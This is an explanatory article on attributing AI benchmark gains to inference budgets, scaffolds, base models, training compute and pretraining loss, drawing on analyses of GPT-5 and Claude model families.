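The inference budget can matter as much as the scaffold, as GPT-5.6 Luna's scores at medium and maximum effort showed. If a company raises the budget when it releases a new model, readers can't tell from the two published scores which change helped.

The remedy is to test each model at several budgets and plot its score against tokens or cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* does something similar by connecting one model's results at different reasoning levels. The vertical distance between two models' curves is the gain in score at the same budget, and the horizontal distance is the reduction in tokens or cost at the same score. If the old model's curve flattens below the new model's score, a larger budget alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

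Single scores can miss an improvement altogether. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million. It used almost nine times fewer tokens, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

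It is safest to report the inference budget in both tokens and price, because neither is ideal for attribution. A token from a larger model takes more computation, and a price includes the company's profit margin and any discounts.

METR draws these curves with a method that takes little compute. It runs a model once with a large budget, then counts any attempt that hadn't finished by a lower limit as a failure at that limit. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly flattened at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. The method may underestimate scores at lower limits, because the model has access to its remaining token count and might finish sooner if its budget were truly small.

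### Reasoning models and longer answers

Reasoning models are trained with RL to work through problems at length before answering, which makes the effect of the inference budget especially hard to separate from that of training. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that most of their gains come from the longer answers that RL makes possible. He used data from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) to compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the starting point for 3.7.

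Ord plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it used and fitted a trend line. He then used the line to estimate what the newer model would score if it used as few tokens as the older one. The difference between that estimate and the older model's actual score was the gain from RL at equal length. He attributed the rest of the rise to longer answers.

| Benchmark | RL at equal length | Longer answers | Share from longer answers |
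|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI had used the same two models and split the improvement roughly evenly between training and inference, measured in compute-equivalent gain. It attributed all of the newer model's improvement with extended thinking off to training. But even in that mode, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one. Ord's method attributes the effect of those extra tokens to inference, which is fairer if the aim is to compare models at equal output length.

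His method depends on a guess about the starting model. If Anthropic made other improvements between the two versions, some of the points he credits to RL came from those improvements, which would strengthen his conclusion.

The more serious difficulty is that RL and length interact. On MATH level 5, the reasoning model's answers were up to 30 times as long, but the data include no answers of that length from the older model. If the older model couldn't have used the extra tokens at all, adding length first would gain nothing, and adding RL afterwards would gain all 34 points. Adding RL first, as Ord does, gives RL 6 points and length 28. The Shapley method, which averages the two orders, would give RL 20 and length 14.

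Ord accepts that RL teaches the model to use long answers. His 82% is best understood as the share of the gain that requires extra inference compute for every answer, not the share that would have survived without RL.

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), extended the argument to agents. He used METR's curves to find the budget at which each model reached a given time horizon, then divided that budget by the horizon's length to get an hourly cost. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that unsustainable growth in inference spending was driving part of METR's trend, though he warned that METR had only estimated the costs of OpenAI's models.

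Redwood Research, in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), replied that inference costs can rise for two reasons. A model may take on longer tasks, which would also cost more if a human did them, or it may spend more on tasks of the same size. The important quantity is

relative cost = cost of the AI doing a task / cost of a human doing it.

If a new model does tasks four times as long at four times the cost, its relative cost is unchanged, but at eight times the cost, its relative cost doubles. Relative cost therefore rises only when inference costs grow faster than task length. Redwood suspected that in 2025 they mostly didn't, but it illustrated the argument with invented data. In a forum discussion of the post, a commenter who appears to be Ord pointed out that hourly costs could still rise at important points on Redwood's curves.

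A later post on Redwood Research's blog checked this empirically using METR's runs. Successful model runs on tasks near the model's 50% time horizon cost about 3% as much as human work, with no upward trend across models. That figure relies on estimated prices and includes only successful attempts, which are probably cheaper than average.

The check also showed that Ord's hourly costs are too high because they are calculated by dividing the budget per task by the model's time horizon. That horizon depends partly on the model's successes at much longer tasks, so the budget must be large enough to cover those too. GPT-5 needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but its successes on tasks of that length had a median cost of $1.29.

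Redwood therefore has the better case on METR's trend, where the tasks themselves get longer. But its reply doesn't undermine Ord's analysis of Sonnet, in which the newer model used far more inference compute on the same mathematics problems. Epoch AI reports that the cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year, so even a gain that relies on heavy spending soon becomes cheaper.

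An outsider can apply Redwood's distinction to a new score by comparing inference spending on items that the old and new models both solved. If spending rose on those items, the larger budget may explain part of the gain. If total spending rose only because the new model also solved longer tasks, the budget is a less likely cause.

### Models trained for their surroundings

These comparisons work best in a setting that suits both models equally. There may be no such setting if a developer trained one of the models for a particular scaffold, as with K2-Horizon on Terminal-Bench.

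*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) describes OpenForge RL, a direct test of this effect on a benchmark of assistant tasks. Researchers trained one version of a model in the ZeroClaw scaffold and another in ZeroClaw and two other scaffolds, OpenClaw and Codex. They then ran both versions on the benchmark in OpenClaw and in Codex.

| Gain over the base model | Tested in OpenClaw | Tested in Codex |
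|---|---|---|
| Trained in ZeroClaw only | 3.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Trained in all three | 9.5 points | 20.3 points |

When tested in Codex, the model trained in all three scaffolds improved over four times as much as the model trained only in ZeroClaw. Its familiarity with Codex probably explains much of the difference, but its training was also more varied, which could have helped it in any scaffold.

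Testing each model in its developer's own scaffold counts this familiarity as part of the gain. Testing both in a shared scaffold may lower the score of a model that is unfamiliar with it, or favour one whose training resembled the test. Even simple scaffolds may not be neutral. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe, a scaffold that generates several possible actions and picks the highest-rated one.

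A company's own scaffold does not always give its model an advantage. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) tests how well models can improve scaffolds. Models working in their developers' own scaffolds did better in only 10 of 20 comparisons with OpenCode and 6 of 20 with mini-SWE-agent. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues suggest that training Claude inside Claude Code might explain why the combination did very well on one benchmark, but they had no data to test this.

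Long reasoning causes the same problem. Turning it off makes the budgets more equal, but a reasoning model's training may not have prepared it to work that way. Giving an older model the same long budget may be no fairer if that model never learned to use one. Starace turned reasoning off for all five models, so those scores may not predict how the models compare with reasoning on.

ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, now accepts results from two scaffolds. The standard one carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while the other preserves the model's reasoning. The first treats all models alike, and the second is closer to how some developers intend their models to work. A scaffold can go too far by including strategies for the test itself. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar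 game with a hand-built scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

When no setting is neutral, two gains should be reported. One is measured with each model in its best scaffold and budget, and the other with both models in scaffolds that neither was trained in. In the OpenForge experiment, someone using the ZeroClaw-trained model in Codex would gain 4.6 points, even if the developer could truthfully advertise a larger gain in ZeroClaw. Companies seldom disclose which scaffolds they trained in, so an outsider should test in several and report the range.

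## Finding out what was trained: base models and training compute

Once fair testing has shown that a gain comes from the model itself, it helps to know whether the model has a new base model and how much compute its training used. The base matters because pretraining can't explain a difference between two models that share one. Companies rarely disclose this information, so outsiders infer it from the facts in a model's answers, the price of using the model and the company's hardware.

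### Which GPT-5 models had a new base?

OpenAI's GPT-5 series shows how hard this can be. OpenAI published these details for five models in the series:

| | Stated knowledge cutoff | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Maximum context in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | $1.25 / $10 | 400,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | $1.75 / $14 | 400,000 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | August 2025 | $1.75 / $14 | 400,000 |
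| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | $2.50 / $15 | 1,050,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | $5 / $30 | 1,050,000 |

Most outside analysts think GPT-5.5 has a new base model, but they disagree about GPT-5.2. Some think GPT-5.2 had a new and probably larger base, which OpenAI reused for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Others think GPT-5.5 was the first in the series with a new base. They cite leaks and note that the models are broadly similar, with a few regressions, which is what more RL on one base would produce. If they are right, GPT-5.2's whole gain over GPT-5.1 came from mid-training and post-training; otherwise, new pretraining may explain part of it.

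The jump in the stated cutoff means that OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 on newer text, but the company could have added that text in mid-training without starting a new pretraining run.

A more informative test is to ask a model about events from many different dates and plot its accuracy by date. Outside analysts did this for OpenAI's models with questions about people's deaths. If a base model saw little text about some period, every model built on it should do badly on questions about that period, so matching dips in accuracy suggest a shared base.

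GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 appear to share a dip in performance on late 2023. One explanation is that all three started from GPT-4o's base and had mid-training on text from the first half of 2024. GPT-5.2 doesn't have that dip, which suggests a different base, but it has a deeper one from mid-2024 to mid-2025, even though its stated cutoff is August 2025. GPT-5.4 does well on early 2025 and GPT-5.3 doesn't, so OpenAI may have redone the mid-training between them while keeping the base.

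There are several reasons to doubt these readings:

- The test measures more than knowledge. A model may know about a death but decline to give a date, or it may guess when it doesn't know. Older GPT-4 models seemed to beat newer GPT-5 models, which could reflect refusals or weaker memory for obscure facts.
- A model may know about recent events and still deny them. Gemini 3 Pro has insisted that the year couldn't be 2026 and treated later events as fiction. GPT-5.2's deep dip could have a similar cause.
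- Accuracy fades gradually near the cutoff, partly because people have had less time to write about recent events. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from about 0.5 to below 0.1 and stayed there for roughly half a year. One analyst put the end of GPT-5.5's original training data at the close of 2024, about a year before the stated cutoff.
- Matching curves don't prove that two models share a base. A company could pretrain a new model from scratch on the same text and reproduce the old dips. Different curves aren't proof of separate bases either, since heavy mid-training on later text about 2023 could fill in an old dip.

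### Tokenizer, price, speed and official hints

The tokenizer is the software that splits text into tokens. During pretraining, a model learns a separate set of numbers for each token in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so replacing the tokenizer later is difficult. A new tokenizer is therefore strong evidence of a new base model. For example, OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, so GPT-4o is unlikely to be just GPT-4 with more training. An unchanged tokenizer is weak evidence of a shared base, because companies can use one tokenizer for many base models. If a company doesn't publish its tokenizer, outsiders can send the same text to two models and compare the billed token counts.

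Price gives a rough idea of size, since larger models cost more to run. In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used price to estimate that GPT-4.5 was only about 5 times as large as GPT-4o, though its output tokens cost about 15 times as much. The group reasoned that running a large model across many chips adds extra costs, and that OpenAI may have raised the price to discourage use. Prices can also change for reasons unrelated to size. GPT-5.4 cost more than GPT-5.2, but it also accepted much longer inputs.

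A model's response speed can reveal differences in design. Epoch AI measured how long four models took to begin replying as prompts got longer. The delay grew with the square of the prompt's length for GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, but almost in proportion to length for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. If the delay grew very differently for a company's new model than for its old one, a plausible cause would be a new internal design, and so a new base. New chips or software for running the model could also change its speed.

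Official hints help when they are specific. OpenAI's Greg Brockman reportedly said that he thought of GPT-5.5 as a new pretraining run. Some listeners wondered whether "thought of" meant that it wasn't literally new, and that OpenAI had instead done RL on the scale of pretraining. A plain statement that two models have the same base, or different ones, would be stronger evidence than all the signs above.

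The evidence moderately favours a new base model for GPT-5.2. The knowledge cutoff and price both changed, and the missing dip is harder to explain with mid-training alone. But these signs are less independent than they look, because a large mid-training run on newer text could change both the cutoff and the curve.

Whether OpenAI reused the same weights may not matter much for attribution. If it pretrained a new model with the same design, size and compute on slightly newer text, pretraining would probably explain little of the gain. An outsider should therefore also ask whether the pretraining became larger or better.

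### The AI Futures Project's family tree

Before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the AI Futures Project used knowledge cutoffs and prices to infer how OpenAI's earlier models were related. It treated GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as base models, although all three had some post-training. It guessed that OpenAI had made its reasoning models by training these further, and its "mini" models by distilling larger ones.

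OpenAI used the name o3 for two models. It announced o3 in December 2024 with very high scores, then released a model called o3 in April 2025 with substantially different ones. The AI Futures Project's best guess was that the December model came from GPT-4o and the April model from GPT-4.1. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the two models differed, but not what each was built on. The December model also used about 100 times as much inference compute on ARC-AGI. Comparing the two sets of scores to measure the effect of training would therefore involve at least two confounds, the possible change of base model and the difference in inference compute.

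The knowledge curves later suggested that GPT-4.1 was itself GPT-4o's base with newer text added. Whether that makes it a new base may be mostly a disagreement about words. The AI Futures Project counts a base model given more pretraining on new text as effectively a new base, while others would call it the old base with mid-training. Two analysts can agree on everything OpenAI did and still disagree about whether the base was new, so it is safer to state what training the company added.

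Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text, is another way to check whether models share a base. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives almost equal losses for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which is consistent with all three having started from the same base model.

The group's forecast for GPT-5 was less accurate. The group expected OpenAI to build the model on GPT-4.5, or a new base of similar size, and to use about 10²⁷ operations in total. The knowledge curves suggest that OpenAI instead used GPT-4o's much smaller base.

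### Two ways to calculate training compute

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. If the size of the model and its training data are known,

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the total. For the largest K2-Horizon model (375 billion parameters, 15.1 trillion tokens), the formula gives about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations if all the parameters were active.

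If the hardware is known instead,

compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Suppose a company uses 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 90 days at 35% utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so

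20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. An analyst who assumes the wrong format will get a compute estimate that is off by a factor of two, even with the right chips and dates.

The inputs for estimating training compute are often missing. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models. A lab's total spending is a poor substitute, because one training run may account for little of it. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the AI Futures Project's 2025 rate of about $2 billion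 for 10²⁷ operations, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost around $200 million, or about 2% of that quarter's spending. The rest could go to serving customers, experiments or other models.

When both formulas fail, Epoch AI sometimes works backwards from benchmark scores. It used this method to estimate 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations for Claude 3 Opus and 3.6 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it labels both figures low-precision. These estimates can't be used to explain the same scores, because it is circular to infer more compute from a higher score and then credit the score to more compute.

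### How the errors combine

Both formulas multiply their inputs, so errors multiply too. If every input could be wrong by a factor of two and all the errors point the same way, the total error with k inputs is 2ᵏ. Independent errors partly cancel. If each has a roughly bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, then at the same level of confidence

combined error factor = 2^√k.

| Uncertain inputs | Errors all in the same direction | Independent errors |
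|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 |

With four independent errors, the hardware example's 5.4 × 10²⁵ becomes a range from about 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 2.2 × 10²⁶. This range is sixteenfold, so two models could differ greatly in compute without the estimates showing it. Utilisation is rarely wrong by a factor of two, since 70% would be well above the usual range. The number of chips and the length of the run are usually harder to estimate.

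Errors in the parameter and token estimates aren't always independent. Analysts who don't know how much text a company used often assume a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. The first formula then becomes 6 × ratio × parameters², so doubling the parameter estimate quadruples the compute estimate.

Parameter estimates can be wrong by much more than a factor of two. One researcher tested models on obscure facts, on the theory that larger models remember more of them, and estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Critics found ambiguous questions and errors in the answer key, and their corrected estimate was about 1.5 trillion, with wide error bars. Even a correct estimate from this method may not fit the compute formula, because the formula needs the number of active parameters, and knowledge probably depends on all of a model's parameters.

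### Did GPT-5 use less compute than GPT-4.5?

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it scored higher on useful tasks such as coding. This would make GPT-5 an exception to the common assumption that a better model used more compute.

Epoch AI bases its argument on the methods behind reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024. Before then, companies typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimated that the new methods let a company use roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute and still get the same performance. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, spending $20 million on pretraining and the same amount as before on post-training would match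 its performance, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million.

That explains why OpenAI was able to use less compute, but not why it did. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or post-trained a smaller model until its total training compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, post-training data and spare compute for experiments. Competitors were also pressuring OpenAI to release something soon.

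The argument depends on several assumptions. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks. The dollar figures are illustrative and don't show OpenAI's actual spending. The conclusion also holds only if GPT-5's post-training stayed fairly small. Epoch AI cites an estimate that companies could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending on it would grow from $2 million to $200 million in eight months, matching the cost of GPT-4.5's pretraining in the illustration.

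The evidence that GPT-5 shares GPT-4o's base makes Epoch AI's conclusion more plausible, because it suggests that OpenAI didn't do another pretraining run as large as GPT-4.5's. It doesn't establish how much RL OpenAI did afterwards.

The conclusion also applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute once experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It also points out that a larger model may have generated some of a smaller model's training data, which makes it unclear whether the larger model's training should count too. If GPT-5 learned from GPT-4.5's outputs, GPT-4.5's pretraining contributed to GPT-5's scores.

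### Anthropic's statement about 10²⁶ operations

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of training compute. He wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. He said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far fewer.

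The claim's exact wording affects which models it covers. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, backslashN (2026) first took it to mean that Anthropic's frontier models mostly stay below 10²⁶. Vladimir Nesov replied that the claim concerns most of the year's Claude models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the limit. He thought Opus 5.5 was probably above it too.

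The statement also covers only released models, not the stronger ones that Anthropic uses internally. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the totals include RL and other post-training. But each total covers one training run and excludes the many experiments that precede it. It is less clear whether the totals include the compute used to generate training data with other models, or which number format the operations used.

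The statement conflicts most clearly with Nesov's own estimate for the Opus 4 models. He had guessed that Anthropic pretrained them with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, at least three times the new limit. After the statement, he revised several inputs:

| | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
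| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Compute from the formula | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

The compute estimate fell by a factor of four, although neither input to the formula changed by more than a factor of two. To make the smaller model fit Anthropic's prices and likely profit margins, Nesov also lowered his assumption about how efficiently the company runs its chips when serving customers. The new figures agree with the statement, but that doesn't confirm them, because many other combinations also give a total below 10²⁶.

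McCandlish's statement doesn't rule out some other estimates. One outside calculation put Mythos at about 10²⁷ operations, based on how many chips Anthropic could have used for three months. That figure could be right if Mythos is one of the exceptions, but it is more than ten times too high if Mythos is below the limit. The statement doesn't affect Epoch AI's figures for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because those models came out in 2024.

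Anthropic had corrected outsiders downward before. Willison quotes the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Anthropic contacted in 2025 to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The two corrections suggest that analysts should lower their estimates for Claude models, though not necessarily for other companies' models. Anthropic also has a reason to publicise low figures. 机器之心 reports that laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for regulating frontier models, and that Anthropic has been calling for 10²⁵ instead.

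Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's pretraining losses on the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capability, so total training compute has become a poor guide to a model's capability. He thought a company might even stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations on one run.

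McCandlish's figures fit that view but can't establish it, because compute could have grown by any amount below an upper limit. A company could train one model with 10²⁵ operations and the next with 9 × 10²⁵, a ninefold increase, and both would be under 10²⁶. To judge how much compute contributed to a gain, an outsider needs a compute figure for each model.

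## Comparing models built on the same base model

Outsiders rarely know how much compute each model used, but they don't need to know this to compare two models that had the same pretraining. Any difference in score must come from later training or from how the models run at test time. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on the quality of their base models, and both sets include models that had nearly the same quality of pretraining but differ widely in ability.

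### What pretraining loss measures

Both companies published pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in a long text, takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages the results and reverses the sign:

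loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

A model would have a loss of 0 if it were certain of every correct token, and 0.69 if it gave each one a probability of 0.5. GPT-4o's published loss is about 0.904, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.904, or about 40%. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, because perplexity is e^loss. GPT-4o's perplexity is about 2.5, as if the model were choosing between two or three equally likely tokens each time.

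Loss describes the base model, so it leaves out whatever RL adds. Reasoning before answering can greatly improve a finished model's results, but it doesn't lower the model's loss, as 杨 (2026) points out in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*. Loss is useful for attribution because it tracks pretraining separately from most of what comes later.

A model's average loss per token depends on the text and on the tokenizer. Suppose a model's losses on a file add up to 90. If its tokenizer splits the file into 100 tokens, the average is 0.90. If another model's tokenizer splits it into 90 longer tokens and the losses have the same total, the average is 1.00, even though both models predict the file equally well.

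### The two disclosures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures for 13 of the company's models, starting with GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wanted AI developers to use the measure for shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured them all on one fixed sample of its own code, held out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model, with most of the fall since GPT-4 coming in 2026.

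Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's losses, which fell from 0.313 for Claude 1, in March 2023, to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that each company measured loss on its own code, so the levels can't be compared. Anthropic's losses are much lower than OpenAI's, but that may be because its code is more repetitive, not because its base models are better.

Comparisons within one company are safer but still have weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's held-out sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for that. Another objection is that a test on code makes recent models look better than they are, because developers now train on more code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of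 the base models of 19 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix. Losses on the three were strongly correlated, and the choice of text didn't change his main result. This weakens the objection, though OpenAI's training data may differ from that of the models he tested.

Kaplan also published scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The public ECI uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so a point on AECI isn't exactly equivalent to a point on the public index.

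### From GPT-4o to o1 and o3

The most useful figures concern four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. The losses and AECI scores below are Kaplan's, as 机器之心 reports them. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives the same AECI scores. The last column comes from Epoch AI and uses the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

| | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
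| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |

OpenAI's o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o on AECI, although the two models have the same loss. On the public index the gap is 13.9 points and the intervals are far apart, so chance and Anthropic's choice of benchmarks are both unlikely to explain it. Epoch AI finds that the best public score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so the gap is about a year of progress.

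Those 15.5 points are the combined effect of everything after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning, RL and the extra tokens that o1 uses to reason before it answers. That also includes mid-training if OpenAI measured the loss before that stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3 and credits much of the gain to RL. This is plausible, especially if RL gets the credit for teaching the model to use long answers, but the losses and scores alone can't establish it, because they only rule out better pretraining as the main cause.

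GPT-4o is also an imperfect stand-in for "o1 without reasoning training", because OpenAI could have improved its ordinary post-training in the seven months between the two releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August and November 2024, and the November version scored only 0.6 points more than the original on the public index. Ordinary updates therefore seem to explain little of o1's lead, although the margins of error are several points wide.

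For o3, the choice of starting point matters more. The AI Futures Project guessed that OpenAI built the released o3 from GPT-4.1, which appears to be GPT-4o's base with newer text added. GPT-4.1 doesn't reason at length before answering, yet it scores 137.5 on the public index. If the guess is right, about 8.7 points of the 18.3-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 came with GPT-4.1, from newer text and better ordinary post-training, and 9.5 came with o3. Crediting the whole gap to reasoning training would roughly double its apparent effect.

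### How much near-equal loss proves

The losses of GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002. Whether that is negligible depends partly on how far the loss could fall. Some text is unpredictable, so there is a floor below which no model's loss can go, and as 杨 notes, nobody knows where it is. Close to the floor, a tiny fall in loss could reflect a large improvement. But OpenAI's unreleased model reached 0.732 on the same sample, so the floor is no higher than that. GPT-4o was at least 0.172 above it, and o3's base closed only about 1% of that distance.

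Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o suggests the same conclusion. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower, and its AECI score was 10 points higher. At that rate, a 0.002 drop in loss would correspond to about 0.7 points, much less than the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

Near-equal loss doesn't prove that two models share a base model. The loss is an average over one sample of code, and two different base models could have the same average if one predicted the code itself better and the other predicted the comments better. The average also contains little direct information about a model's knowledge of science or history, which other benchmarks test.

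Some training choices can change the loss without changing how good the finished model is. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include how quickly the developer lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, and whether the test text has the same format as the training text. He raised them as ways for a company to evade a limit on loss, but a company could also make them for ordinary reasons. Comparing the losses of two base models therefore doesn't reliably show whether one is better.

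Small differences between base models can also have large effects later in training. In Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiments, a small share of relevant pretraining data determined whether RL worked. Such a difference might barely change the average loss on unrelated code. If o1's base model was trained on slightly more worked reasoning than GPT-4o's, some of the 15.5 points would come from that data, even though the losses match.

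The losses are also useful for judging GPT-5.2, where it is disputed whether the model had a new base. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, with improvement resuming at GPT-5.3. So even if GPT-5.2 had a new base, that base was probably not much better at predicting code, and better pretraining is unlikely to explain much of the model's gain over GPT-5.1. A new base could still have helped indirectly, for example by being cheaper to run, which would have let OpenAI do more RL.

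### The model that OpenAI didn't release

GPT-4.5 had a better base than o3 but scored 12 points lower on AECI. Kaplan uses the pair to argue against limits based on loss alone, since such a limit would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. It is tempting to conclude that reasoning training matters more than pretraining, because it added 22 points and the better base added only 10. Setting out the scores as a table of possible models shows what is missing:

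| AECI | Ordinary post-training | o3's post-training and longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base with a loss of about 0.90 | 127 (GPT-4o) | 149 (o3) |
| Base with a loss of 0.876 | 137 (GPT-4.5) | Unknown |

If the two effects added up, the fourth model would score 159. But a better base might gain more or less from the same RL. For a company that already had o3's methods, the better base would add 16 points if the fourth model scored 165, but only 6 if it scored 155. Outsiders can't tell which is closer, because OpenAI hasn't published a score for a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5.

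The gains of 10 and 22 points also depend on the size of each change. A larger improvement in pretraining would presumably have added more than 10 points, and a shorter period of RL would have added fewer than 22. The 10 points also aren't purely the effect of the base model, because GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o and probably had different post-training.

### Three versions of Claude Sonnet

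Anthropic's figures contain a similar comparison. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, updated it that October (people often call the update Claude 3.6 Sonnet), and released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.279 for all three.

| | AECI | Public ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130.0 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 132.9 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) |
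| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 140.5 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |

Rounding could hide small differences in loss, but probably not important ones. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5, the loss fell by 0.029 and AECI rose by 29.4 points, or about one point for each 0.001. Much of that rise must have come from better post-training, so a difference of 0.001 probably accounts for less than one point. The three Sonnets span 10.5 points, far more than a difference that small would explain.

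The first step, of 2.9 points, is small but fairly easy to interpret. Neither version had the extended thinking mode that Anthropic introduced with 3.7, so that mode can't explain the gain. Post-training is the most likely cause, possibly with some mid-training. It is less certain that there was a real gain, because the public interval for the October version just includes 130.

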